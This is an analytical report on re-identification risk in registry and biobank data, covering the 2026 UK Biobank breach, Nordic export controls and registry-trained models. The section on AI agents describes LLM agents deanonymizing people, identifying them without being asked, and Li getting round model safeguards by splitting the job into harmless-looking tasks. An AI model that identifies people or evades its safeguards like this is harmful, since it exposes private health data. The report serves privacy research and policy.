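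Family links narrow the group in the same way. Suppose Kirsten has two children, each of whom could have been born in any month of a 15-year span, or 180 months. Knowing one child's birth month divides the group of 32 by 180, which leaves 0.2. Knowing both leaves 0.001. Neighbours, in-laws and former husbands know these months without any research. The links also expose her relatives, because whoever finds Kirsten's row in a dataset like FinRegistry can follow the codes to her parents, siblings and children. Viippola and colleagues note that the first-degree links are enough to construct a family tree of the whole population.

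Older studies of real data support this arithmetic. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87% of the US population. It also cites a study in which four points in place and time were enough to identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Home coordinates since 1971 also track a person's location over time, though they change much less often than phone data.

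The best Nordic evidence that records can be matched without names comes from researchers who had permission to match them. In 1986, the keepers of a study of 15,117 people born in 1953 and living in Stockholm removed all the identifiers. About thirty years later, other researchers wanted to update the study with national registry data, which also had no names. Their algorithm compared the variables the two datasets shared and matched 14,608 people, or 97%, according to *Is there a peer status gradient in mortality?*. The ethics authority approved the matching, which gave the team more data on each person but no names. Having identical variables in both datasets also made the task easier than an outsider's would be. Still, the result badly weakens the idea that removing identifiers makes data anonymous or consent unnecessary.

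In principle, an office could make life sequences $k$-anonymous before releasing them to a team, by blurring or deleting events until at least ten other people shared each person's entire sequence. The result would be close to a set of averages, and useless for training a model of individual lives. $k$-anonymity can also leave sensitive information exposed. If all 11 people in Kirsten's group have the same psychiatric diagnosis, an outsider can learn hers without finding her row.

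### The test on a UK Biobank volunteer

In March 2026 a Guardian reporter found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses in de-identified data from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. Researchers had accidentally put parts of the data online, including a file with millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. The volunteer had agreed to help, and the reporter pinpointed her diagnoses using her month and year of birth and details of a major operation (Digital Health, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, 2026).

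A rough calculation gives about the same result. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so participants' birth dates span roughly 400 months, and about 1,000 of the 400,000 people were born in each month. Half of those are women. Knowing that a woman born in a given month had an operation that one woman in 500 has had would narrow the search to about one candidate, even without the operation's date.

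UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, responded within days in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*. He accepted that the possibility of identification "can never be completely removed", but said it requires specific, matching information from another source, which the volunteer in this case had supplied herself. He therefore did not consider the test a failure of the approach to confidentiality.

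Collins is right that the test needed outside facts, and a test on one willing volunteer can't show how often it would work. But other people often know such facts or can find them. Colleagues usually know when someone was away for a major operation, and many people have posted both their birthday and their surgery on social media. By warning participants not to post such details, Collins implicitly concedes that they could be used to identify people. The volunteer's help made the test ethical, but it isn't clear that it made the test much easier.

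A match in a national registry would also be more certain than one in UK Biobank. UK Biobank's volunteers are a small share of a country of nearly 70 million, so a single match could be a stranger with the same birth month and operation, while the person in question never joined. A population registry includes everyone, so if the facts are right and only one row fits, it must belong to that person.

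### AI systems that match records to people

Until recently, this kind of matching took skill and patience, and that difficulty protected people about as well as the codes did. Experiments published in 2026 tested whether AI agents (language models that can run code or search the web by themselves) have removed the need for that skill and patience.

The experiment closest to registry data used film ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, took records from the Netflix Prize dataset, in which each person is a code followed by a list of films, ratings and dates. They drew 1,000 people at random and repeated the draw three times. For each target, they copied a few ratings from the person's record, moved half of them up or down by a star, and shifted every date by up to three weeks. The agent received the altered fragment and all 1,000 records, and had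 to find the person's record with no internet access and only general instructions in plain language. The study compared the agent with a matching method that specialists designed for this dataset in 2008, using two settings for how far dates may differ.

| Ratings known | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
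| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With four or more ratings, the old method was so good that the agents could add little. With only two, GPT-5 did better than the old method, while Claude 4.5 did not and its results varied a lot between draws. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved where GPT-5 chose between them using weak clues, such as how close two dates were.

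A experiment with a pool of 1,000 is relevant to a country of six million because month of birth, sex and municipality already narrow Denmark's population to about 32 people, and an agent would start from there. It would then use two half-remembered prescriptions or hospital visits in place of the two film ratings. The comparison is imperfect, because many people have the same common prescriptions while tastes in film vary widely. Every target in the experiment was certain to be in the pool, which is also true of a population registry.

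Other experiments tested whether an AI agent can collect the outside facts needed to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues summarised what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had written, all of whom had linked their profiles to their real names. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the summaries, then gave them to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at between $1 and $4 per attempt. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample favours the agent, because people who link their forum account to their real name have probably not tried very hard to stay anonymous.

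A smaller test avoided that bias. The AI company Anthropic had published redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews to ordinary AI agents with web search, which linked six to specific scientific publications and so to their authors. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 of the interviews without splitting the job this way and judged that they had identified nine people, though nobody can fully verify the matches.

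None of these experiments used registry data, but together they suggest that finding facts about a person and matching them to a coded record now cost a few dollars and need no expertise. Under the GDPR's preamble, authorities judging whether data is anonymous should consider the cost of identifying someone, the time it takes and the available technology. As the cost falls, some data will no longer count as anonymous.

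Ko and colleagues also found that AI agents can identify people without being asked to. They built test cases in which two sources shared clues about one person, and gave agents either an ordinary analytical task or an explicit request to identify the person. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases when given the ordinary task, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked to. An instruction to respect privacy could suppress this, but the agents then did their actual task less well. Registry rules forbid attempts to identify people, which makes sense for human researchers, who rarely identify someone by accident. But if a team uses an AI agent to clean its data, the agent might identify someone without anyone on the team having tried.

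Data holders can use the same tools before they release anything. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a test in which a simulated attacker reads a document about a patient and makes a shortlist of people it could describe. The method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the real patient is on the list. If the list has only three names, the holder can withhold the document or redact it further. The test is for written case summaries, so an office would have to adapt it to dated sequences of codes.

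### Why known cases are so rare

If people are this easy to recognise, we would expect more victims. Defenders of registry research reply that researchers who could identify someone won't necessarily do so. Researchers work under contract on controlled systems, have little to gain from learning about a stranger's calf injury, and could lose their careers over it.

Statistics Denmark lets users look at individual rows on the screen to check their work, but they must never try to identify anyone, including themselves. A user who takes microdata out in order to identify someone permanently loses access on the first offence, and the institution that owns the project loses access for three months.

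The rules end with examples based mainly on breaches Statistics Denmark has seen since 2014, and none involves an attempt to find out who somebody is. In one, a user emails a list of coded identity numbers to get help with an error. In others, a program or log file contains a few rows of data, or someone borrows a colleague's login because of a deadline. Collins similarly writes that in 14 years, with more than 20,000 approved scientists, UK Biobank has no evidence that anyone has identified a participant against their will.

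This is decent evidence that registry research has not led to blackmail or public exposure, since victims would probably have complained. It is weaker evidence that no researcher has read the records of someone they recognised. Statistics Denmark finds breaches largely by scanning and logging the files that users send out. These checks would catch the researcher who carelessly sent out a log file, but not one who recognised a former husband, read his diagnoses and closed the file without sending anything out.

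The argument about motive also depends on who has the data. An epidemiologist has no use for Kirsten's medical history, but an insurer, a stalker or a foreign intelligence service might. Contracts and career risks do little to restrain them, so her protection depends on keeping the data from them. The Guardian's reporter could run the test only because data had already left the controlled systems. The argument is therefore strongest for records that stay inside a secure research environment, and it covers a trained model only while the model stays there too.

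## Secure research environments

For a long time, offices that approved registry projects sent researchers a file, which the researchers kept on their own computers and promised to protect. Most Nordic statistics offices now keep the file on their own servers. Researchers log in remotely, run their programs there and take away only the results. This makes it harder to copy the data unnoticed, because it has to leave the server through a channel that the office controls. Offices differ a good deal in how closely they monitor that channel.

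### The Five Safes

The usual checklist for these systems is the Five Safes, which grew out of four "safes" that the UK's Office for National Statistics published in 2003. It is still the official approach in Britain. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) focuses on it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). The table compares how Denmark applies the Five Safes with how UK Biobank, the British volunteer study, applied them before a serious breach in April 2026. UK Biobank's version comes from a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

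| Safe | Question | Denmark | UK Biobank before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Approved project proposal | Approved health research in the public interest |
| People | Will the users follow the rules? | An authorised institution answers for each user | Vetted researchers at approved institutions |
| Data | How much do the data reveal? | Pseudonymised, limited to what the project needs | Pseudonymised, with some risky fields removed |
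| Settings | Can users take the data away? | Analysis on the office's own servers | A contract on data security and, from 2021, a cloud platform as well |
| Outputs | Do the results reveal anyone? | Minimum counts, scanning and checks on some files | Review of publications, but not of exported files |

A system can make up for weakness in one row with strength in another. Registry microdata will always be weak on "data", because the details that make a life sequence useful also make it recognisable. The Nordic systems therefore depend mainly on "settings" and "outputs", and a project that would use whole registers for a foundation model depends on them even more.

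The Five Safes framework sets no minimum standard. UK Biobank could list a measure under all five headings, although its measure for "safe outputs" was having staff read the articles researchers published, and its measure for "safe settings" had for years been a signed contract.

### From authorisation to export in Denmark

Suppose a doctoral student in Aarhus wants to study injuries like Kirsten Holm's. The student's institution must already have authorisation from Statistics Denmark, and a named manager there takes responsibility for everyone who works under it. Statistics Denmark's rulebook, *Datasikkerhedsregler under mikrodataordningerne* (2022), then requires two agreements. In the user agreement, the student accepts the security rules and acknowledges that the data are confidential under the Criminal Code. In the affiliation agreement, the manager accepts responsibility for the student.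 Researchers abroad can get access only through a Danish institution that takes responsibility for them in the same way.

The student may work at the institution or at home, but not in a library, in a café or on a train. The student must log out before leaving the desk, since a screensaver is not enough. Two users may look at the same screen only if they are in the same room and both have access to the project. The student may not photograph the screen or write down a number from it to take to a meeting.

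Results have to go through a transfer tool. Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results* set three conditions:

- The file contains no microdata, including pseudonymised identity numbers on their own.
- Every table cell covers at least 3 observations, or more for some registers (5, for example), and nobody can work out a hidden number from the others. Graphs should meet the same standard as if the user had turned them back into tables.
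- The file is of a type on the office's list.

The list covers spreadsheets, text, PDFs, images and program code. It also includes the dataset formats of the statistics packages SAS, SPSS and Stata, so restricting file types does little by itself to keep microdata inside the environment. The list has none of the usual formats for neural network weights.

When the student uploads a file, software scans it for anything that looks like microdata. A warning does not block the transfer. The student has to add a comment explaining what the file contains and tick a box to confirm that it follows the rules, and can then download it. Afterwards, staff check files that the scanner flagged, files it could not scan, files over 1 megabyte, and a random 10% of all transfers.

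Releasing small files after an automated scan, then having a person check a random 10% of them, is quick for researchers and suits an office whose users mostly make honest mistakes. The random checks are a fair deterrent to repeated misuse, because someone who exported 20 such files would have only about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that none would be checked. They are a poor deterrent to a single improper export, which has a 90% chance of going unchecked. Because the checks happen after release, the file is already on someone's laptop when a checker finds a problem.

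### How a hidden number comes back

The Danish Health Data Authority runs a separate system for health records, with stricter rules. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater* (2025), named by the authority's Danish title, sets a minimum of 5 observations per cell unless the numbers clearly cannot point to anyone. It includes this example of a table that users may not export:

| Category | Total | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
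|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 42 | 77 | 13 |
| B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 56 | 43 | 9 | < 5 |

The user has hidden the small number in row C but left the total, and anyone can subtract:

$$56 - 43 - 9 = 4$$

Deleting the totals or also hiding the 9 would solve this. With the 9 hidden, a reader would know only that the two hidden numbers add up to 13. If the table also had column totals, the user would have to hide two cells in another row too, such as the 12 and the 6 in row B. Otherwise, a reader could subtract the visible numbers from the Variable 3 total of 23 and recover the hidden 4 ($23 - 13 - 6 = 4$). Statistics Denmark recommends merging categories instead where possible, which avoids this problem.

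Subtracting a figure in one table from a figure in another can also reveal a small count. One team might publish that 310 women aged 50–54 in southern Denmark had a torn calf muscle in 2012, and another that 309 of these women were not archive clerks. Both numbers are far above any minimum, but together they reveal that exactly one archive clerk had the injury. Anyone who knows Kirsten's age and job might guess that she is the clerk. The authority says it chose a minimum of 5 over the theoretical minimum of 3 because of this kind of risk. So many people publish figures from the health registers that nobody can compare a new table with all the old ones. A higher minimum makes such disclosures less likely but cannot rule them out.

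The authority also requires that its staff can read every exported file. Users may not protect files with passwords or put one archive inside another, and each permitted file type has its own size limit. The authority treats sending an unreadable file or trying to get around the technical limits as seriously as sending microdata.

### Sanctions for whole institutions

If the authority finds exported microdata, it immediately closes access for the user and for everyone else at the institution. Access stays closed until the institution has explained what happened and planned how to prevent it. The authority then decides on a sanction, using this guide:

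| Breach | Institution: first / second / repeated | Researcher: first / repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting microdata by accident | 1 month / 2 months / 3 months | 1 month / 3 months |
| Exporting microdata on purpose, for example to fix an error | 2 months / 3 months / 3 months | 2 months / permanent |
| Trying to identify people | 3 months / 3 months / permanent | Permanent |
| Sharing a password or access | 1 month / 2 months / permanent | 3 months / permanent |

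Tables with cells that are too small get milder treatment. A single mistake normally costs nobody their access, though repeated ones can.

Cutting off a whole university department's access because one student sent out a log file seems harsh, but Statistics Denmark, which has a similar system, argues that institutions know their users far better than it does and must be able to vouch for them. The threat gives colleagues a reason to check each other's files. It could also give them a reason to keep quiet about a mistake, so both offices treat self-reporting as a mitigating circumstance. Statistics Denmark also ignores self-reported breaches when it sets later sanctions. These incentives are sensible for people who want to keep their access, but they do much less to restrain a temporary employee who is about to leave.

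### Who checks in Finland, Sweden and Norway

The other large Nordic systems put the check in different places.

| System | Who checks results | When |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Denmark | The user and a scanner, then staff for some files | Staff check after the file has left |
| Kapseli (Findata, Finland) | Findata's staff | Normally before release |
| MONA (Statistics Sweden) | The user, with logging and spot checks by the office | Mostly after the file has left |
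| microdata.no (Norway) | Software | Before the user sees the result |

Norway's microdata.no is the easiest environment to join but restricts its users the most. Researchers at approved institutions can use it without applying for each project because they never see individual records. They type commands, and the system returns statistics after slightly altering the counts and trimming extreme values. They can use only the methods it offers, so they cannot train a life-course model there. Norwegian researchers who need individual records apply for them and work in other secure systems, such as the one run by the University of Oslo.

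Among the systems that let users write their own programs, Kapseli gives the best protection because a reviewer can stop a file before it leaves. This takes staff time and makes users wait. MONA and the Danish system avoid most of that work and delay by trusting users to export files before review. For tables, either order is reasonable, since a reviewer in any of these countries can read a table and see whether a cell is too small.

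### Computing power

Offices built these environments for people who run regressions, and many users can share an ordinary server for that. Training a neural network takes far more arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its guess and four more when the computer works out the adjustment. The Dutch fertility model had 8 million weights and about 19 million life sequences. If an average sequence had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take about $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The table assumes that a graphics processor, a chip that does many simple calculations at once, manages $10^{14}$ useful operations a second and an ordinary server $10^{12}$.

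| Model size | One graphics processor | One ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million weights | 76 minutes | 5 days |
| 1 billion weights | 6.6 days | 22 months |

Training usually takes several passes over the data, and teams run many versions that fail. Training a small model on a server without graphics processors is therefore inconvenient, and training a large one is infeasible.

An office can buy the processors, but they are expensive and would stand idle between projects. It can instead approve a larger computer elsewhere that meets the same security standard. Finnish law allows this by letting researchers use approved environments other than Kapseli. Teams that start from an existing language model also have to import it, and operators who are strict about exports have good reason to be careful about imports too.

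When a secure platform can't run an analysis, the worst solution is to let researchers download the data and run it elsewhere. UK Biobank moved nearly everyone to its own platform in 2024, but the platform could not handle some kinds of image analysis and other very large computations. Imaging researchers abroad objected, and UK Biobank created exemptions that let them keep working with downloaded data. About 200 institutions held exemptions in 2026.

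### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and sent them copies of the data, as was normal at the time. Each institution signed a contract to keep its copy safe, share it with no one and delete it when the project ended. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

UK Biobank launched its Research Analysis Platform in 2021 mainly because the genome data had become too large to send. Everything else remained available for download until August 2024. When UK Biobank announced the end of downloads that summer, it also cited security, but it let teams keep existing copies until their projects ended. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still held such copies, and about 700 other institutions with expired contracts had never confirmed deleting theirs.

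These copies led to repeated exposures on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish the code behind an article, and some researchers uploaded whole project folders that still contained participants' data. Once a file is public, anyone can copy it. UK Biobank's committee concluded that the real remedy is to leave researchers with no local data to upload. This is convincing, because training can't prevent every mistaken upload among thousands of people.

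The platform marked every file that UK Biobank supplied as non-downloadable, but it let researchers download files they had created, because they needed their results. No person or program checked what those files contained, so a user could alter a supplied table, save it as a result and download it.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' data, and one of them described records on all 500,000 volunteers. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the technology minister told Parliament that the data could include month and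 year of birth, one of the facts the Guardian's reporter had used.

UK Biobank compared the samples with its own records and traced them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. At one hospital, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. Nobody has explained how coded identifiers from a third project appeared in a listing. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Its committee admits, however, that much of this account comes from the institutions involved and that UK Biobank has had little chance to verify it. The problem is not confined to Chinese institutions. Hallam (2026), in *UK*, reported that the minister said Yale had also had its access suspended over a data breach.

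In June, the committee found that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data. Its nine recommendations include auditing whether institutions have deleted old copies, setting up a dedicated security team, and checking everything that leaves the platform. It also wants research into how easily someone could identify participants, partly because trained AI models might reproduce their records. The committee was not very independent. Its chair also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the organisation's general counsel, one of the executives the committee interviewed. But it hired an outside risk expert, who pointed out that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the tip-off.

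UK Biobank had known about the missing check since at least 2025, when it agreed with the government and the health service in England not to put general practitioners' records on the platform until a system for checking outputs was in place. Researchers went on using hospital diagnoses and other data without one. The campaign group medConfidential (*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, 2026) rightly complained in March, a month before the listings came to light, that "safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice". UK Biobank says in its defence that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it had been developing an automated system. That explains the delay, but not why downloads had to stay open in the meantime.

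### The new export limits

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, the minister said that downloads would stop until a new system could control them. Collins at first promised participants a strict limit on the size of exported files. That would have stopped the largest copies, but a file with a code and one diagnosis for each of 500,000 people is only about 6 megabytes, and smaller when compressed. A limit low enough to block it would also block many legitimate results and any sizeable model.

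The later plan relies on checking the contents of the results researchers want to download. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) told researchers that at first they would not be able to download any results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The committee's timetable gives a later date for the automated system, between April and June 2027. Researchers can return only if they and their institutions have completed their training and reports and confirmed that they deleted data from finished projects.

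UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* describes added controls on uploads from untrusted sources. Researchers can no longer request new exemptions to download data, according to UK Biobank's *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026). This closes the previous way around the platform's limits, but the imaging teams will still need computers that can do their work.

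The reopening planned for September was delayed. On 22 October, Collins wrote that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met the requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform.

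### Could it happen in the Nordic countries?

The GitHub exposures would be much harder to repeat in Denmark, where researchers have no copy of the individual records on their own computers. Some risk remains, because users sometimes write coded identity numbers into a program, for example to exclude people with extreme incomes, and then export the program. This reveals a few codes rather than the whole tables that UK Biobank's researchers exposed. Other Nordic offices are closer to the old British model. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare has generally sent approved researchers coded files, which their universities store. The board cannot see whether anyone has deleted these files, so it could have the same trouble with old copies as UK Biobank.

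Borrowed logins are a problem in Denmark too. In an example from Statistics Denmark, a user borrowed a colleague's login and mobile number. The system sends a code to the user's phone as a second proof of identity, but this doesn't prevent borrowing when the colleague is willing to share the code.

Denmark's export controls are stronger than UK Biobank's were. A plain table with 500,000 rows would very likely trigger the scanner, and its size alone would send it to a human checker. But that check happens after the transfer, and being caught a day later would not deter a thief. Kapseli's reviewers would have a real chance of stopping the same file. If Denmark wants to host projects that hold nearly all the data on nearly the whole population, it should at least hold back flagged and oversized files until someone has looked at them. It has far fewer users than UK Biobank, which had to notify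 28,582 researchers of the closure, so it could probably do this without hiring 80 people.

Denmark also has more power over its data users than UK Biobank does. Every user works through a Danish institution that could lose its access, and the user agreement cites Danish criminal law. UK Biobank could ban a hospital in another country, but it had to rely on the hospital's assurance that it no longer had the data.

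None of the breaches in Statistics Denmark's rulebook involves a sale, but UK Biobank had seen no sale either until the anonymous email arrived.

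## Models trained on registry data so far

Researchers have already trained several models on the kind of data that these environments protect. How well the models work matters legally as well as scientifically, because researchers may use health records without consent only if the research requires them. The large models work, but where researchers have so far compared them with a good simple method, the difference has usually been small, and in the most thorough comparison the simple method performed better.

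### life2vec

The Danish model life2vec was the first prominent model trained on registry data. Savcisens and colleagues built it from two registers covering 2008 to 2015. One holds every taxable income a resident receives, with details of the job and the employer, and the other holds hospital contacts. The vocabulary has just over 2,000 tokens, including 704 diagnosis categories. Each person's sequence opens with a sentence on sex, birth month, birth year and origin. Sequences can hold up to 2,560 tokens, and the researchers dropped the oldest events for the roughly 1% of people whose sequences were longer.

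In pre-training, the model had to fill in blanks and also classify each sequence of events as intact, reversed or shuffled. For the second task, the computer rearranged the contents of events in 10% of cases but left the dates in place. It either reversed the whole sequence or swapped random pairs. A model can often fill in a blank from the events right next to it, so the second task pushed it to take account of the order of a whole life.

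The model represents each token as a list of 280 numbers. Each layer adjusts every token's list using the lists of other tokens, a step called attention. Half of the attention units cover only the 38 nearest tokens and half cover the entire sequence, so a hospital stay in 2009 can affect how the model represents a job change in 2015. The model then condenses the sequence into one list per person, and a small extra network turns that list into a prediction.

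The main test was to predict who would die in the four years after 1 January 2016, among people aged 35 to 65. Kirsten Holm, who was 54 on that date, would have qualified. Few people of that age die, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would nearly always be right. The team therefore used a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

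$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correctly predicted deaths and survivals, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrongly predicted deaths and survivals. Life2vec scored 0.41 after a correction for people who had emigrated or disappeared. If 1,000 of 100,000 people die and a model with that score picks out 1,000 people as likely to die, about 415 of them would die, compared with about 10 if they were picked at random. Most of the people the model picked would still be alive.

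Life2vec's score was 11% better than the baselines, which included life tables based on age and sex, logistic regression, a simple neural network and a recurrent neural network, an older design for sequences. Only the recurrent network used the same sequences as life2vec. Logistic regression and the simple network used only counts of how often each token appeared over a year. The team did not test ensembles of decision trees, the method that later won the Dutch fertility contest, so the 11% probably overstates the advantage over the best simple method.

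Savcisens and colleagues also varied the data and found that performance kept improving as they added more. Details about employers made a large difference with or without the hospital records. This is the best Danish evidence for requesting broad data, although it concerns a single outcome. The model still failed to predict some deaths. The team examined five deaths among the people the model had rated least likely to die, and the causes were two accidents, a heart attack, a brain tumour and cervical cancer.

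With the article, Savcisens and colleagues published a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Its limits are strict:

| Subject | Model card |
|---|---|
| Users | Denmark-based academics in fields such as economics, sociology and healthcare, and staff of Statistics Denmark |
| Uses | Research only, such as testing the method or studying how life events relate to outcomes |
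| Ruled out | Judgements about specific individuals, public release, and deployment in government or private institutions |
| Licence | Not for public use or distribution |

According to life2vec's model card, performance differed a lot between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, and performance after 2020 cannot be guaranteed. The developers call the model a research prototype and want it audited before anyone uses it even to inform policy.

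The model's code is public, but researchers can get the weights only under Statistics Denmark's research scheme. That scheme is also open to government agencies, NGOs and private companies, which the model card does not list as intended users. If a company asked for the weights, Statistics Denmark would have to decide whether the card is binding, and it would not be neutral because its Data Science Lab helped develop the model.

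### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M's developers trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers, according to *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They used registries only to test it. The model represents each person as a sequence of tokens, in which each diagnosis appears once, at the age when it first appears. The sequence also includes sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. A decade without a new diagnosis would otherwise add no tokens, even though a person's risks change with age, so the team inserted "no event" tokens at random, on average one every five years.

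The model has 2.2 million weights, about a quarter as many as the Dutch fertility model. The developers tried many sizes and found that around 2 million worked best for this amount of data.

Delphi-2M predicts both what happens next and when. For each possible event $j$ it produces a daily rate $\lambda_j$. The probability that $j$ is the next event, and the average wait until any event, are

$$P(j) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad E(T) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

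The training loss covers both the event and its timing. The rates can be converted directly into risks. For example, if a disease has a constant rate of 0.0001 per day, the chance of getting it within a year is $1 - e^{-365.25 \times 0.0001}$, or about 3.6%.

Such predictions are usually scored by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who gets the disease than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 across diseases when predicting a person's next diagnosis, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. It predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors use, and death better than standard indices, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test.

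The developers then tested the finished model on Danish registry data covering 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80. They gave it each person's diagnoses up to the start of 2016 and compared its predictions with what happened in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, even though they had changed no weights and the Danish data did not cover smoking, drinking or body mass. Denmark could therefore have had this level of accuracy without training a model on Danish records. A model trained on those records might do better, but the test did not include one.

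Delphi-2M learned some patterns that reflect record-keeping instead of disease. Hospital records were missing for some volunteers, and the model predicted sepsis at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital data as for people who had none. A model trained on Nordic hospital registries could learn a similarly misleading pattern about people who only ever see their family doctor.

### Swedish lives as ordinary text

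*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* addresses the problem that official codes change over time. Until 2007, for example, Sweden had one industry code for recycling scrap metal, and afterwards it had four. A model with an artificial vocabulary would treat the new codes as unrelated to the old one, while a language model can use the wording of their descriptions. The researchers therefore turned annual records from 2001 to 2013 into sentences, such as one describing a person's move from Halmstad to Göteborg in 2006.

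The task was to predict who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, which 13.6% of people did. The team trained each model on a million life stories and tested it on about 350,000 others.

| Model | Precision averaged over all cut-offs | Share of movers found | Share of predicted moves that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.409 | 72% | 31% |
| BERT, 110 million weights | 0.461 | 58% | 43% |
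| Qwen3, 596 million weights | 0.467 | 59% | 43% |

The last two columns exaggerate the difference between the language models and logistic regression. The language models raised fewer false alarms largely because they predicted fewer moves, and they also missed more movers. The average of the accuracy for movers and the accuracy for people who stayed is 73% for all three models. The language models have a real but modest lead in the first column, which doesn't depend on where the cut-off is.

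The life histories made a bigger difference than the choice of model. A small neural network given only each person's starting profile scored 0.348 on the measure in the first column. Adding the yearly events raised its score to 0.429, and replacing the network with Qwen3 raised the score to 0.467. All of this work took place inside Lund University's secure computing facility.

### FINe-Health and the model that "does nothing"

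Finland's plans are the most ambitious. In June 2026 Business Finland, the national trade and investment agency, chose FINe-Health as one of six projects to share €30 million, according to Computer Weekly. The team has three years to train a model on national health data of the kind collected in FinRegistry, together with a genomic database covering about a tenth of Finns. It will also study how clinicians and planners work, and build prototypes that it hopes health technology firms will develop into products.

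Arto Klami told Computer Weekly that a foundation model sitting in a secure computing environment "does nothing". This is true of a model meant for doctors, but less true of population-level analysis for planners, which Klami expects to be the first use. If a planner wants to know how many diabetes patients to expect in Oulu in 2035, an approved analyst can run the model in the secure environment and export a table with the answer. The project would still have to show that its forecasts beat simple projections by age and sex.

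If, as Klami suggests, most of the benefit depends on moving the model to clinics, the permit authority also has to assess the risks of moving it. An applicant who counts the benefits of using the model in clinics should not be able to present its risks as if it stayed in the secure environment.

Clinical use is also scientifically difficult because foundation models mostly learn which events tend to occur together, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what effect it will have. Samuel Kaski, who directs the institute running FINe-Health, told Computer Weekly that the problem of learning causes from data is far from solved. The project's researchers plan to work on it, but a model good enough to guide treatment is still a research goal that Finland cannot count on reaching in three years.

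### Contests with simpler methods

The most thorough comparison is *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, from September 2026. The organisers asked researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Twelve teams used registers on family, work, income, housing and social networks, but not health. The organisers withheld the outcomes for 30% of the roughly 5.9 million people and used them to score the entries.

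They scored each entry by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall $R$ (the share of actual parents the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Entry | F1 |
|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees with about 100 hand-picked variables | 0.59 |
| Transformer similar to life2vec, 8 million weights, pre-trained on about 19 million life sequences | 0.57 |
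| Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on written life stories | 0.57 |
| Boosted trees with added data on relatives, neighbours and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, the weakest entry | 0.38 |
| Organisers' baseline with a few demographic variables | 0.19 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small flowcharts, each correcting some of the errors of the ones before it. They are quick to train, and the winning team used the software's default settings. The team that used Llama had added a boosted-tree model's prediction to each life story, and attributed most of Llama's score of 0.57 to that prediction.

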